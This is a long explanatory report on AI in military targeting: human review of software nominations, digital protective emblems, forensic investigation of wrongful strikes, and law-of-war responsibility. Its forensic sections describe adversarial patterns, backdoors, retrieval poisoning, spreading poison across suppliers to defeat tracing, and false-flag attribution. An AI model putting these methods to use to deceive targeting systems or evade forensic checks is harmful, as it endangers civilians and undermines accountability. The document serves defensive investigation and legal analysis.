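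The reviewer should write down what the original image shows before seeing the software's label. If the two differ, the case should go to another person, because the cadets' experiment shows that people asked to reconsider sometimes give way. Trainers can also slip known false nominations into exercises and count how many each reviewer catches. If a reviewer approves 20 out of 30, their signature on a real nomination is very weak evidence that the target is correct.

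### Human approval as a safeguard

The best argument for human review is that people and models make different mistakes. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes small changes to an image that led a model to label a school bus an ostrich. No person would make that error, so the paper calls human control a "fail-safe". A reviewer who examines the image independently counts as a second source in the 10,000-building calculation, because the deceiver's pattern does not affect them.

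The Pentagon also presents its software as a support for human judgement. Its AI chief, Stanley (2026), told the House Armed Services Committee in May that Maven's engineers had studied how people decide under pressure and built tools to "amplify human judgment". As evidence, Stanley cited a fourfold rise in users, an eightfold rise in daily AI data consumption and faster targeting in the war with Iran. These figures measure use and speed, not whether people judge better. If the two rises cover the same period, daily data consumption per user doubled, which hardly suggests that users have more time to check each nomination.

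Errors would still happen without the machine. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Critics mostly accept that a careful person could catch a false target, but they doubt that the person will have the chance. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative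 Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing covered one side of the dispute.

Human Rights Watch argued in June that a decision-maker who sees only the software's account of a site is applying the law to information they can't test, and that the screen may not show when that information is wrong. The organisation wants a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until there are rules to prevent this. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, fears that faster targeting will make judgement "procedural rather than reflective". *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) warns that operators may defer to a system even when they have evidence against it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that this bias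 is strongest where autonomy is most useful.

Whether a human reviewer can catch an imperceptible change is disputed, and the answer depends on what the reviewer is looking at. Someone who examines the original photograph of a bus will still see a bus, because the change is too faint to notice. They will reject a false label if they identify the object themselves, but approve it if they only check whether anything looks odd. A reviewer who is given only a row in a table can't make either check.

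The software's own explanation is a poor substitute for checking the nomination. Amoroso and colleagues describe an altered picture of a truck that a model still labelled correctly, although its explanation pointed to the cloudy sky behind the truck. A deceiver might instead alter a picture so that the model produces a false label with a plausible explanation. In *AI Knows Best?*, the tutors' advantage over the online participants was no longer significant when the AI provided written explanations.

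Review by someone new to the case helps much less with a radar image, which few people can read, or with a database, where a false entry looks just like a true one. Approval also protects only against false targets, because the reviewer never sees a launcher that the detector missed.

Human review can guard against an altered photograph if the reviewer has the original and enough time. Its value against a false record depends on how good the reviewer's other sources are. If the reviewer sees only the system's summary, their approval puts a person's name on the decision without adding any evidence for it.

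### Markers that prove protection

Much of this work would be unnecessary if a clinic could prove that it is a clinic. The red cross on its roof is meant to do that, but anyone can paint one, and a detector can miss it. Since about 2020 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has been developing a digital emblem, a sign that computers can read and check.

The project is meant to protect the servers, networks and data of medical and humanitarian organisations from cyberattack, not their buildings from missiles. The ICRC published a study of the idea in 2022, and in 2024 an international conference of states and Red Cross and Red Crescent societies encouraged further work on it. By 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, had a working group on the subject. These are steps towards a common standard, but targeting systems can't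 yet rely on one.

Felix Linker and David Basin of ETH Zurich published a design called ADEM in 2023. In ADEM, a hospital signs a short statement that a certain system is protected, and authorities such as governments sign a statement vouching for the hospital's key. Anyone can check both signatures without revealing that they are checking. An armed force won't use a protective marker if checking it warns the opponent of an attack.

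To help check a planned strike on a building, the signed statement would also have to contain the building's coordinates, or troops could record a clinic's signal and replay it from an ammunition store. It would need an expiry date as well, because the emblem would otherwise go out of date in the same way as the target database.

Even then, as with a signed dataset, the signature would prove who had made the statement but not that it was true, or that troops hadn't moved into the hospital since. If the government vouching for the hospital is a party to the war, its opponent has reason to doubt the statement. Troops could steal a key or get one with an official's help, and each discovered misuse would make commanders less willing to trust emblems that were used honestly.

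The other risk is that a machine-readable sign makes hospitals easier for everyone to find, including a force that attacks them on purpose and criminals who want to extort money from them. Some hospitals may sensibly decide not to use it, and others will lack the equipment or lose power in the fighting.

For that reason, a missing emblem must never count as evidence that a site is military. If 60 per cent of clinics had one, a system that relied on the emblem alone would classify the other 40 per cent as unprotected. A deceiver could also make a real clinic look like a target by jamming its signal or getting its key cancelled. A valid emblem, like a match on the no-strike list, should stop a strike until someone has explained it. If the emblem is missing or invalid, all the other checks should still apply.

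## Investigating a wrongful strike: honest error, malfunction or deception

Suppose every check fails and a missile hits the clinic in the old warehouse. The investigators have a crater, a list of the dead and a log in which a detector labelled the building "military storage, 0.82". An honest error, a malfunction or a deception could explain that log. In an honest error, everything worked as designed, but a record was out of date, or a person or model misclassified the building. In a malfunction, some part of the equipment or software failed. In a deception, someone altered the data to mislead the system. These causes can combine, because a deceiver may exploit an outdated record or a faulty sensor.

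### Two strikes that needed no deceiver

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, and MSF had given the US military its coordinates. The crew meant to hit a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized.

According to the US military's own investigation, published in April 2016, the crew had taken off in a hurry without a full briefing, and the aircraft could not send video or electronic messages because its equipment had failed. The crew moved away to avoid a suspected missile and then entered the correct coordinates, but from that distance the targeting system pointed at an empty field. They looked for a nearby building that matched a description from Afghan forces and chose the hospital. When the aircraft came closer, the system pointed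 at the right building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target. Before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that they were on the no-strike list.

The investigation attributed all of this to human error and equipment failure, but someone who saw only part of the evidence could build a good case for deception. The dead data link looks like jamming, the coordinates that led to a field look like the result of false navigation signals, and the misleading description looks like a planted report. MSF called for an independent international inquiry, but the United States and Afghanistan did not agree to one.

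Two clerical errors were enough to cause the American strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that an officer had the street address of the Yugoslav arms agency but not its exact position, and estimated the position from house numbers on parallel streets. The estimate fell on the embassy. Checks against databases of protected sites did not reveal the mistake because the databases still listed the embassy at its old address. A deceiver could have caused the same strike by falsifying the same two pieces of data.

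### Four questions to keep apart

An investigation of possible deception has to answer four questions, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone alter the data? | Independent copies, edit histories, remains of a pattern at the site | Whether the alteration affected the decision |
| Did the alteration cause the strike? | Running the decision again with and without it | Who made the alteration |
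| Who altered the data? | Access logs, supplier records, witnesses, captured documents | Why they did it |
| What did they intend? | Orders, messages, the choice of place and time, repeated acts | Whether the law treats that intention as a crime |

An army might, for example, print tarpaulins with a pattern that hides its lorries from drones. Staff at a clinic mend its roof with a discarded one, the drones' detector labels the roof as military storage, and a missile hits the clinic. Investigators can prove that the pattern is artificial, that it caused the false label and which army printed it, but nobody meant to draw fire onto the clinic.

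Doubts about the separate answers also compound. Suppose the investigators are 90 per cent sure that someone altered the data. Assuming that is true, they are 80 per cent sure that the alteration caused the strike. Assuming both are true, they are 60 per cent sure who altered the data and, if they are right about that too, 70 per cent sure that this party wanted the clinic hit. The probability that the whole accusation is true is about 30 per cent (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7).

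### Preserve the evidence

Some of the evidence lasts only seconds. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence in an AI system by how quickly it disappears, and advises investigators to start with the shortest-lived evidence they can reach. The contents of the processors' working memory disappear first, because the next request may overwrite them. The exact text that a language model received, data in transit and the contents of the server's memory come next. Logs and document databases last longer, although staff may change or delete them. The finished model and its training data last longest.

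For the clinic, the investigators need:

- the raw image, with its recorded time and position, from before any software compressed it or drew a box on it
- the target database and no-strike list as they stood at the moment of nomination, with their edit histories
- the passages that the search software passed to the language model
- the exact model, its settings and the confidence threshold
- a record of what the reviewer saw and clicked
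- photographs and fragments of the roof

Investigators should compute a hash (a short number derived from the contents) for each file, as a supplier does when signing a dataset. They should give the hashes to someone outside the chain of command so that any later change to a file can be detected.

The evidence that best explains a failure is often the hardest to reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's supplier can examine the training data and trace the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm has only its logs and reaches a conclusion with medium confidence. The regulator sees only the assistant's outputs, reaches a conclusion with low confidence, and then learns that the supplier has already updated the model. After a strike, the contractor,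 the armed force and an outside human rights group would be in much the same positions.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun want systems to keep a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties each output to the model version, settings and data behind it. The record matters because a military that adopts new commercial models within 30 days of their release, as the Pentagon now aims to, may replace the model several times before an inquiry ends. Dehghantanha and Homayoun offer their procedure as a starting point, and nobody has yet evaluated it on a body of real investigations.

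### Replay the decision

The investigators next run the preserved model on the preserved image. If the score is again 0.82, the model and the image are enough to produce the false label, which fits honest error or deception. If the score is different, either something malfunctioned on the day or the investigators failed to preserve something that affected the score, such as a setting or a step that resized the image.

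A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one replay is weak evidence. If the model calls the clinic a weapons store in 60 of 100 runs, its original answer was typical. If it does so in only 2, the original answer was a rare result, or the investigators don't have the exact text the model received.

Investigators should start the replay at the sensor, not at the detector. In Kunduz the image of the hospital was accurate, but the coordinates were matched to the wrong place on the ground, so rerunning only the last step would have missed the error. Investigators can also show the original screen to 20 reviewers who don't know about the strike. If 18 of them approve the target, blaming the person who approved it on the day would explain very little.

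### Remove the suspected pattern or record

Suppose the raw image shows a sheet with an odd pattern on the clinic's roof. In a copy of the image, the investigators replace the sheet with ordinary roofing and run the detector again. If the score drops from 0.82 to 0.10, the label depended on the sheet. If it drops only to 0.80, the sheet may be a failed deception, but it didn't cause this label.

Any edit can change a label, so the investigators should try several kinds of replacement roofing and also edit equally large areas elsewhere on the roof. They should choose the suspected area before testing it. If a random edit changes the label 1 per cent of the time, someone who tries 50 unrelated areas has a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of finding at least one that changes it, even if nobody tried to deceive the system.

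*BEAGLE* (2023) automates a version of this test for backdoors. The software splits a misclassified image into a clean version and a trigger, then adds the trigger to other clean images to see whether they get the same wrong label. Because the software searches for a trigger that has this effect, success on the images used in the search is weak evidence, so investigators should repeat the test on new images.

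Even a pattern that has the same effect on every image may be a shortcut the model learned by accident, as when a model learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. If most training pictures of military stores happened to include blue tarpaulins, the model could mislabel a clinic with one on its roof as a military store. Removing the tarpaulin could then correct the label, even though nobody had tampered with the data.

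With text, the investigators delete the suspected passage from a copy of the document database and ask the same question again. Finding the passage is harder, since the database may hold millions. A planted passage works only if the search selects it and it pushes the model towards the false answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a tool built around these two conditions. The tool takes small groups of the passages that best match the question and checks whether each group makes the model repeat the false answer. It stops when enough groups no longer do. It then scores each passage on how well it matches the question and how much it raises the chance of the false answer, and sorts the passages into two clusters, planted and genuine.

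In tests against nine kinds of attack on five collections of questions, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of the genuine passages it examined and missed less than 1 per cent of the planted ones. After the team deleted the flagged passages, the attacks worked at most 1 per cent of the time. An older tool missed up to 87 per cent of the planted passages in one kind of attack, because instructions inside them misled the language model it used as a judge. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes another tool, which found more than 80 per cent of the planted text in a balanced setting. Keeping its false alarms under 10 per cent requires different settings from those that find the most planted text.

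RAGOrigin starts from an answer already known to be false, and it can't distinguish a planted passage from an outdated one. The analyst's six-year-old note calling the clinic a weapons store was true when written, but the tool would probably flag it because it matches the question and produces the false answer. Only the edit history or the original author can show whether someone planted or changed the note.

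### Retrain without the suspected data

If the sheet fools this detector but not others trained on different images, the training data may contain poison. The investigators can retrain the model without the suspected batch and see whether it still mislabels the clinic. Removing any data changes a model a little, so they also need to retrain it without a random batch of the same size. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter against poisoning, makes this comparison in its tests, using matching random seeds and repeating the training three times. If nine of ten models trained without the suspected batch label the clinic correctly, but only one of ten trained without a random batch does, the suspected batch contributed to the error. If about five of ten are correct in each group, the label was borderline regardless of which batch was removed.

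Often nobody knows which batch to suspect. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from one misclassified input and discard innocent training data until only the poison is left. Their software sorts the examples into two groups according to how each would change the model's parameters. It then makes the model "unlearn" one group, by further training that removes the group's influence, and checks whether

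L(F⁻(x), y) ≤ L(F(x), y)

Here x is the misclassified input, y is its wrong label, F is the original model and F⁻ is the model after unlearning. The loss L is low when the model is confident in the wrong label. If unlearning a group doesn't reduce that confidence, the group didn't cause the error, and the software discards it and splits the remaining data again. In one test, the average loss corresponded to 91 per cent confidence in the wrong label. Unlearning a group without poisoned data raised this to 98 per cent, because poisoned data then made up a larger share of what remained. Unlearning the poisoned group cut it to 0.1 per cent.

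Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4 per cent of the examples that the software flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 per cent of the poisoned examples. In one test, 5,000 of 50,000 images were poisoned, and the rates imply that the software found about 4,945 of them and wrongly flagged about 25 others. It also worked when the trigger was a real pair of glasses. When attackers added 10,000 altered images to confuse the tracing of another backdoor, the share of flagged examples that were poisoned fell from 99.8 to 94.1 per cent, but the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.8 to 21 per cent.

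These rates assume investigators have the model, all its training data and the exact input it got wrong, and that the attacker supplied at most half of the data. The image tests used models that label a whole picture, not detectors that search a landscape for objects.

The same software can help rule out poisoning. Adversarial examples and ordinary errors depend on fine details of the whole model, so unlearning either group of data should disturb them. If the software can't discard a group in its first round, it rules out poisoning. Shan and colleagues tried this on 2,000 adversarial examples and 500 ordinary errors, and it was right every time. But it doesn't distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary errors, which may be what matters for the sheet on the clinic's roof.

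Investigators who find poisoned data can try to trace it to a supplier by removing one supplier's data at a time, retraining the model and seeing when the error disappears. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) shows that this test can fail completely if two suppliers delivered the same poison. For example, if 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, and two contractors each delivered 250, removing either contractor's data leaves the backdoor in place, so both look innocent. The UTrace method instead ranks suppliers by how strongly their most relevant examples pushed the model towards the wrong answer during training. It remained effective when attackers spread the poison over several suppliers.

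Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) also traced poisoning to its contributors, this time in models that many participants train together, and report success on five datasets in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. However, *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) points out that methods for such models typically assume the developer stored details of each training step. A developer who kept only the finished model can't recover those details after a strike.

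### Compare with past errors

How much all these tests prove depends on how often the system makes the same mistake without being deceived. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend keeping ordinary error as the null hypothesis, the explanation that stands until the evidence refutes it. The detector in the district of 10,000 buildings wrongly flagged about 100 of them without any deception. If investigators expect a deceiver to cause one false flag in the same district, the odds that a given false flag came from deception rather than ordinary error start at 1 to 100.

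Suppose that removing a suspected pattern changes the label in 50 per cent of deceptions (in the others, the investigators pick the wrong pattern or the deceiver has used several) and in 1 per cent of ordinary errors. In the clinic's case the label changes. The odds become

(1 ÷ 100) × (0.50 ÷ 0.01) = 1 ÷ 2

which is a probability of one third. The same result follows from counting cases. Among 100 deceptions and 10,000 ordinary errors, the label changes in 50 deceptions and 100 ordinary errors, so two thirds of the cases with a changed label are honest. If the label hadn't changed, the probability of deception would have fallen from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

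The table gives the probability of deception after a changed label, under other assumptions.

| Starting odds of deception | Label changes in 5% of ordinary errors | In 1% | In 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 50% | 83% | 98% |
| 1 to 100 | 9% | 33% | 83% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 33% |

Nobody knows what probability an investigator should assign to deception before examining the evidence from a wartime strike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list deliberate corruption among the failures that researchers have observed in experiments with advanced AI, but there is no public wartime case in which it made a protected site look like a target. But any undiscovered deceptions would be recorded as ordinary errors, so past records may understate the probability.

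Investigators can do more to estimate how often a comparable edit changes the label in ordinary errors. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, they need to test about 300 past errors and find no label changes. Few armed forces are likely to have kept the raw images for that many errors.

A second, independent piece of evidence helps a great deal. Suppose the access log shows an unexplained login to the system that holds the images, and such logins occur in 20 per cent of deceptions and 1 per cent of honest errors. The odds of deception rise from 1:2 to 10:1, a probability of 91 per cent.

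Investigators can also use past errors to distinguish a planted pattern from an accidental shortcut. If the detector has mislabelled sheds with blue tarpaulins since it entered service, including in countries at peace, an accident of the training data is more likely. If the errors began in one town a week before the strike, deception becomes more plausible.

### Who did it

Several researchers have tried to work out how an attacker altered an image by analysing the altered version. Nicholson (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, trained a network to identify the attack method and its settings. It was right 85 per cent of the time without the original image, using JPEG compression to estimate what the attacker had added. Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering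 of Deceptions*, had already identified attack settings from pixel statistics. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) reports that, on two collections of very small images, a classifier could also identify which model the attacker had used to calculate the change.

These methods match an attack against a list of known ones, so they can mislabel a new attack as the most similar known one. They also depend on faint traces in an image file, which may not survive if the deceiver prints the pattern and a drone films it from the air.

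Even if investigators correctly identify the tool, they still don't know who used it. Suppose 20 groups had the motive and opportunity to deceive the detector, and 12 of them use the same public software. Identifying that software raises the probability that each of the 12 was responsible from 5 per cent to about 8 per cent. A careful deceiver could also use a rival's favourite tool on purpose. Shan and colleagues warn of such "false flag" attacks, in which someone designs an error so that the tracing software links it to an innocent data supplier. They want a person to confirm the result, and reliable records of where the data came from, before anyone acts on an accusation.

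Even if the model was secret, an outsider could have made the sheet using a public model, because patterns that fool one model can also fool others. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), patterns calculated on an adversarially trained model are especially likely to transfer, because they exploit general features that many models share. A pattern that works on the deployer's exact model but not on similar ones would be better evidence of a leak.

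The evidence that identifies people is mostly ordinary, such as who logged in, who paid the contractor and who was on the roof. Investigators may be unable to get much of it, because the missile has probably destroyed the sheet, the people who laid it may be behind enemy lines, and the deployer may refuse to release images that reveal how good its sensors are. Britain's deception over the V-weapons is well documented because the deceivers kept records and later published them, but the source of the false warship positions is still unknown.

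### Two denials that are hard to refute

A deployer that has killed patients can blame a manipulation too faint to see. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a tester who can only run a model may be unable to find a well-made backdoor, so nobody can rule out this explanation by testing. The deceiver can reply that the deployer's model is faulty, which is also hard to refute because models do make such errors, and a model that a bedsheet can fool is arguably faulty anyway. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that a system that behaves differently from one run to the next gives plausible deniability, because failing to reproduce the error in a replay is consistent with every explanation.

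The fairest response is to ask each side for the evidence it would have if its account were true. A deployer that was deceived has a strong reason to keep the raw image, because the image could clear it, so a missing image weakens its claim of deception. Suppose the image goes missing in 10 per cent of deceptions and 30 per cent of honest errors. If the odds of deception were 1 to 100 before the image was found to be missing, they would fall to 1 to 300.

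The deceiver's denial looks weaker if the sheet changes the label on many ordinary buildings while hundreds of other sheets of the same size and colours do not. That result suggests that someone calculated the pattern, but it doesn't show who. Both sides could let a neutral laboratory run these tests on sealed copies whose identifying numbers the deployer had published within hours of the strike. The deployer would then reveal its model only to a few inspectors, though a state at war may not trust even them.

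### When a malfunction looks like an attack

RAND Europe (2026), in *Implications of Adversarial AI on Strategic Stability*, found a risk of escalation because attacks on AI are difficult to tell from malfunctions. The study, which the British foreign ministry supported, ran from September 2025 to February 2026. It combined a review of published work with an expert workshop, interviews, five invented attack scenarios and an analysis of gaps in existing rules. The findings are informed judgements about what could happen, and the study did not measure how often it would. The researchers say the threat to stability may be longer-term, because armed forces are still building AI into their systems. They also expect easily available attack methods to let non-state groups take part, which would make it even harder to establish who was responsible.

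Confusion about the cause of a strike can lead to escalation in two ways. The deployer may blame an opponent for its own software's error and retaliate, or the country whose people died may mistake an error for a deliberate attack. The US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 came close to causing the second kind of escalation. China rejected the American explanation, and crowds attacked US diplomatic buildings in Chinese cities. If an AI system had been involved, Washington could also have claimed that someone had deceived its software, and Beijing would have been even less able to check that explanation.

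RAND Europe recommends reviewing each incident to establish the source and effects of an attack, and committing to prevent a repeat. Such reviews are slow. The Pentagon had still not published its report more than seven months after the Minab strike, but a government under pressure to retaliate may decide within days. In that time, investigators might have replayed the decision and tested one suspected pattern. In the worked example, those checks leave ordinary error twice as likely as deception, so a government that struck back at the supposed deceiver would be wrong at least two times in three.

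## Deciding who is legally responsible

Investigators who prove that a pattern on a roof misled an AI system and caused a strike still have to work out who broke the law. Whoever placed the pattern can blame the force that fired the missile, which can respond that the deception determined the target. Under the law of war, both may be responsible for the same deaths because each has its own duties towards civilians.

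### Rules for both parties

Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states.

| Article | What it says | Whom it binds when one side deceives the other's AI |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | A state must check whether a new weapon would break international law | The deployer |
| 37 | Nobody may kill, injure or capture an enemy by perfidy, but ruses are allowed | Mainly the deceiver |
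| 38 | Nobody may misuse the red cross or other recognised emblems | Mainly the deceiver |
| 48 | Each side must distinguish civilians from military targets | Both |
| 51 | Nobody may attack civilians or attack indiscriminately | Whoever counts as the attacker |
| 57(1) | Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians | Both |
| 57(2) | An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, limit harm to civilians, and cancel if the target proves to be protected | Whoever counts as the attacker |
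| 58 | Each side must protect civilians under its control, as far as feasible | Both |

The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, as White, Kwik and Velenczei note in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). Customary law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as law, binds them to many of the same rules, though the details can differ. The United States holds that customary law doesn't forbid capturing someone by perfidy, while the ICRC holds that it does, according to *Scenario 15*, a legal analysis from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia. The Hague Regulations of 1907, which do bind the United States, forbid killing or wounding an enemy "treacherously".

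Deceiving an enemy is normally lawful. Article 37 permits ruses, which mislead the enemy without breaking any rule of war or inviting the enemy to trust in legal protection. Camouflage, decoys and false information are ruses, as are Russia's striped trucks and tyre-covered bombers. Nothing in the article suggests that a camouflage pattern becomes unlawful because a computer designed it.

Perfidy is much narrower. The deceiver must make an enemy believe that the law protects somebody, intend to betray that belief, and kill, injure or capture a person by doing so. Soldiers commit perfidy if they raise a white flag and then shoot the troops who come to accept their surrender.

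### When a manipulation is itself an attack

Only a party that carries out an attack has the strictest duties. That party must verify the target and apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If a manipulation isn't an attack, the deceiver has only the general duties, such as taking constant care to spare civilians.

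Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. A sticker or a doctored training image isn't violent in itself, but lawyers increasingly look at the effects. A cyber operation counts as an attack if someone could reasonably expect it to cause death, injury or damage, and several states, including the United States, have said this includes foreseeable indirect harm (CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*). One government's position, quoted in CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, gives the example of disabling a military air traffic control system when deaths are foreseeable. Tricking a targeting system is similar, because the deceiver interferes with military software and people die when it fails.

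In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024), a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, applied this reasoning to the deception of AI. The paper sorts manipulations by what the deceiver is trying to achieve.

| Strategy | Example | Is the manipulation an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| False positives aimed at military objects | The deployer's system labels its own tanks as hostile | Yes |
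| False positives aimed at civilians | A gun turret takes patterned shopping bags for rifles | Yes |
| False positives aimed at anything | A drone swarm wastes its shots on buses, barrels or trees | If the deceiver could reasonably foresee the harm |
| False negatives | A pattern on uniforms hides soldiers from a detector | No, though a broad reading says yes if it seriously weakens the deployer's forces |
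| General loss of accuracy | The system makes so many errors that the deployer withdraws it | If the deceiver could reasonably foresee the harm |

The first two strategies aim to cause violence, so the manipulation is an attack even if it fails. A deceiver who turns the deployer's weapons on the deployer's own tanks therefore has an attacker's duties towards civilians nearby. The deceiver has to check that the falsely labelled objects are lawful targets, weigh the expected civilian harm and, where possible, trigger the error when few civilians are close.

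For the third and fifth strategies, legal responsibility depends on what the deceiver could foresee. Suppose a deceiver makes a swarm detect 50 tanks that aren't there. In a desert where 1 per cent of the false tanks would appear near people, the deceiver can expect at most one shot to endanger anyone. In a town where 40 per cent would, the deceiver can expect about 20 such shots, and it makes no legal difference that the deceiver doesn't know or care which 20.

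Timing also affects whether poisoning counts as an attack. Kwik imagines a deceiver who poisons a model a month before its planned use so that it opens fire more readily. The deceiver can't know where the deployer will send the system or who will be there, so the harm is probably too uncertain for the poisoning to count as an attack. The poisoning may still breach the duty of constant care. A backdoor is the form of poisoning most likely to count as an attack, because the deceiver chooses when and where to show the trigger.

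This framework is a proposal, not settled law. Its main weakness is that it depends on the deceiver's state of mind, which investigators of a wrongful strike will find hard to prove. Kwik accepts this and suggests inferring intent from the technique, since someone who plants a precise backdoor almost certainly wanted the result. The framework is more useful beforehand, to a commander who wants to obey the law and needs to know whether handing out patterned sunglasses would count as an attack.

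Decision-support systems make the classification harder. Kwik points out in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024) that false advice causes harm only if a person follows it. The deceiver's responsibility then depends partly on how foreseeable it was that an officer would believe the software. The experiments on human review suggest that this is quite foreseeable, at least when the officer has little time and no other source of information.

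### A hospital made to look like a threat

Suppose the deployer occupies a town, and the deceiver's agents lay a patterned sheet on the hospital roof. The deployer's detector labels the hospital a command post, an officer approves the target, and a missile kills 30 people.

If the agents wanted those deaths, laying the sheet was an attack on civilians. It broke Article 51(2) and may be a war crime under Article 85(3)(a). A deceiver could have a military reason for wanting civilians killed. In a fictional case from Kwik's 2024 article for the Lieber Institute, an armed force hands out toy turtles at a market, and the occupier's automatic guns classify the toys as rifles and shoot dozens of villagers. Public outrage forces the occupier to withdraw all of these guns, so the deceiver gets rid of a weapon it might not have been able to destroy.

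Even if the agents only wanted to draw missiles away from their own artillery, they knew that the missile would hit a working hospital, so laying the sheet was still an attack and just as unlawful. But if the sheet was discarded camouflage that the hospital's own staff had put there, the army that printed it didn't attack the hospital and could hardly have foreseen that the staff would use it.

Whether a deception counts as an attack also depends on who controls the place that is struck. CCDCOE's analysis of redirected missiles stresses that Article 49 defines attacks as violence "against the adversary". A state that hacks an incoming missile and steers it into its own neighbourhood therefore doesn't "attack" that neighbourhood. On this reading, a deceiver who causes a strike on a hospital in its own territory hasn't carried out an attack either. The deceiver would still violate the patients'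 right to life under human rights law, and probably the duties of care in Articles 57(1) and 58.

Kwik's table doesn't distinguish between the two sides' civilians. It classes Britain's false reports to Germany in the Second World War as false positives aimed at anything, although the people at risk were British. If a deceiver wants patients to die, the disagreement affects only which violation it has committed. The disagreement matters more if the deceiver merely accepts a risk to its own civilians, because on CCDCOE's reading the rule of proportionality would not apply.

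### What the deployer still owes

None of this releases the deployer, because under Article 51(8) one side's violations don't free the other from its duties to civilians. The officer who approved the strike on the hospital had to do everything feasible to verify the target, no matter who put the sheet on the roof. If the hospital was on the no-strike list and nobody checked the list, the deployer and the deceiver both broke the law.

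The deployer's duty covers only deceptions it could foresee and identify. Kwik contrasts a deployer that recklessly approves a model built from unchecked data with one that took every reasonable step and still missed an expert's backdoor. The reckless deployer is much more likely to have breached its duty to review weapons under Article 36. The danger is real, since the Pentagon used low-paid online workers to label images for its drone project. It is less clear whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets, because states disagree about whether such software is a weapon, means or method of warfare.

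A commander may rely on a favourable review but has to react to signs that something is wrong. Once a patterned sheet has caused one hospital strike, the deployer can foresee another. The second strike will be much harder to excuse if the deployer keeps using the same detector without new checks.

CCDCOE argues that the duty to take feasible precautions should include protecting a weapon's software against intrusion, but concedes that states have not yet explicitly confirmed this in their practice or legal statements. Since no software is completely secure, a successful intrusion doesn't prove a breach of this duty.

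### When a mistake excuses

A mistake of fact is a false belief about the circumstances, such as mistaking a hospital for a command post. State and individual responsibility for such a mistake are separate questions. The state breaches its duty if its forces failed to do what was feasible, even if everyone involved was honest. CCDCOE says the failure must go beyond a simple error of judgement, but that a state with the means to identify a target precisely may be in breach if it relied on flawed intelligence instead.

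A war crime requires a guilty state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excuses a person only if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. The United States and Israel have not joined the court.

| Before the hospital strike | The deployer's state | The officer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff made every feasible check, and the deception survived them all | Probably no breach | No crime |
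| Staff believed the label and skipped a check they had time for | Probable breach | Probably no war crime, but possible discipline |
| The officer suspected that it was a hospital and approved anyway | Breach | Possible war crime (lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough) |
| The officer knew that it was a working hospital | Breach | War crime |

The second row matters most for AI, because people can easily skip a check in good faith when the system labels a target with high confidence. The row also describes how an outdated record could lead to a strike like the one in Minab, even if nobody was trying to deceive the system.

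Responsibility is harder to divide when either party's conduct alone would have caused the deaths. In one of CCDCOE's cases, a state relies on poor intelligence and mistakenly fires a missile at a civilian neighbourhood. Another state, unaware of the mistake, hacks the missile and steers it to a slightly different spot in the same neighbourhood so that it can accuse the first state of a war crime. CCDCOE concludes that the hack caused the deaths. It adds that the first state may not have committed any breach, because some lawyers think that careless verification breaks the rule only if it leads to harm.

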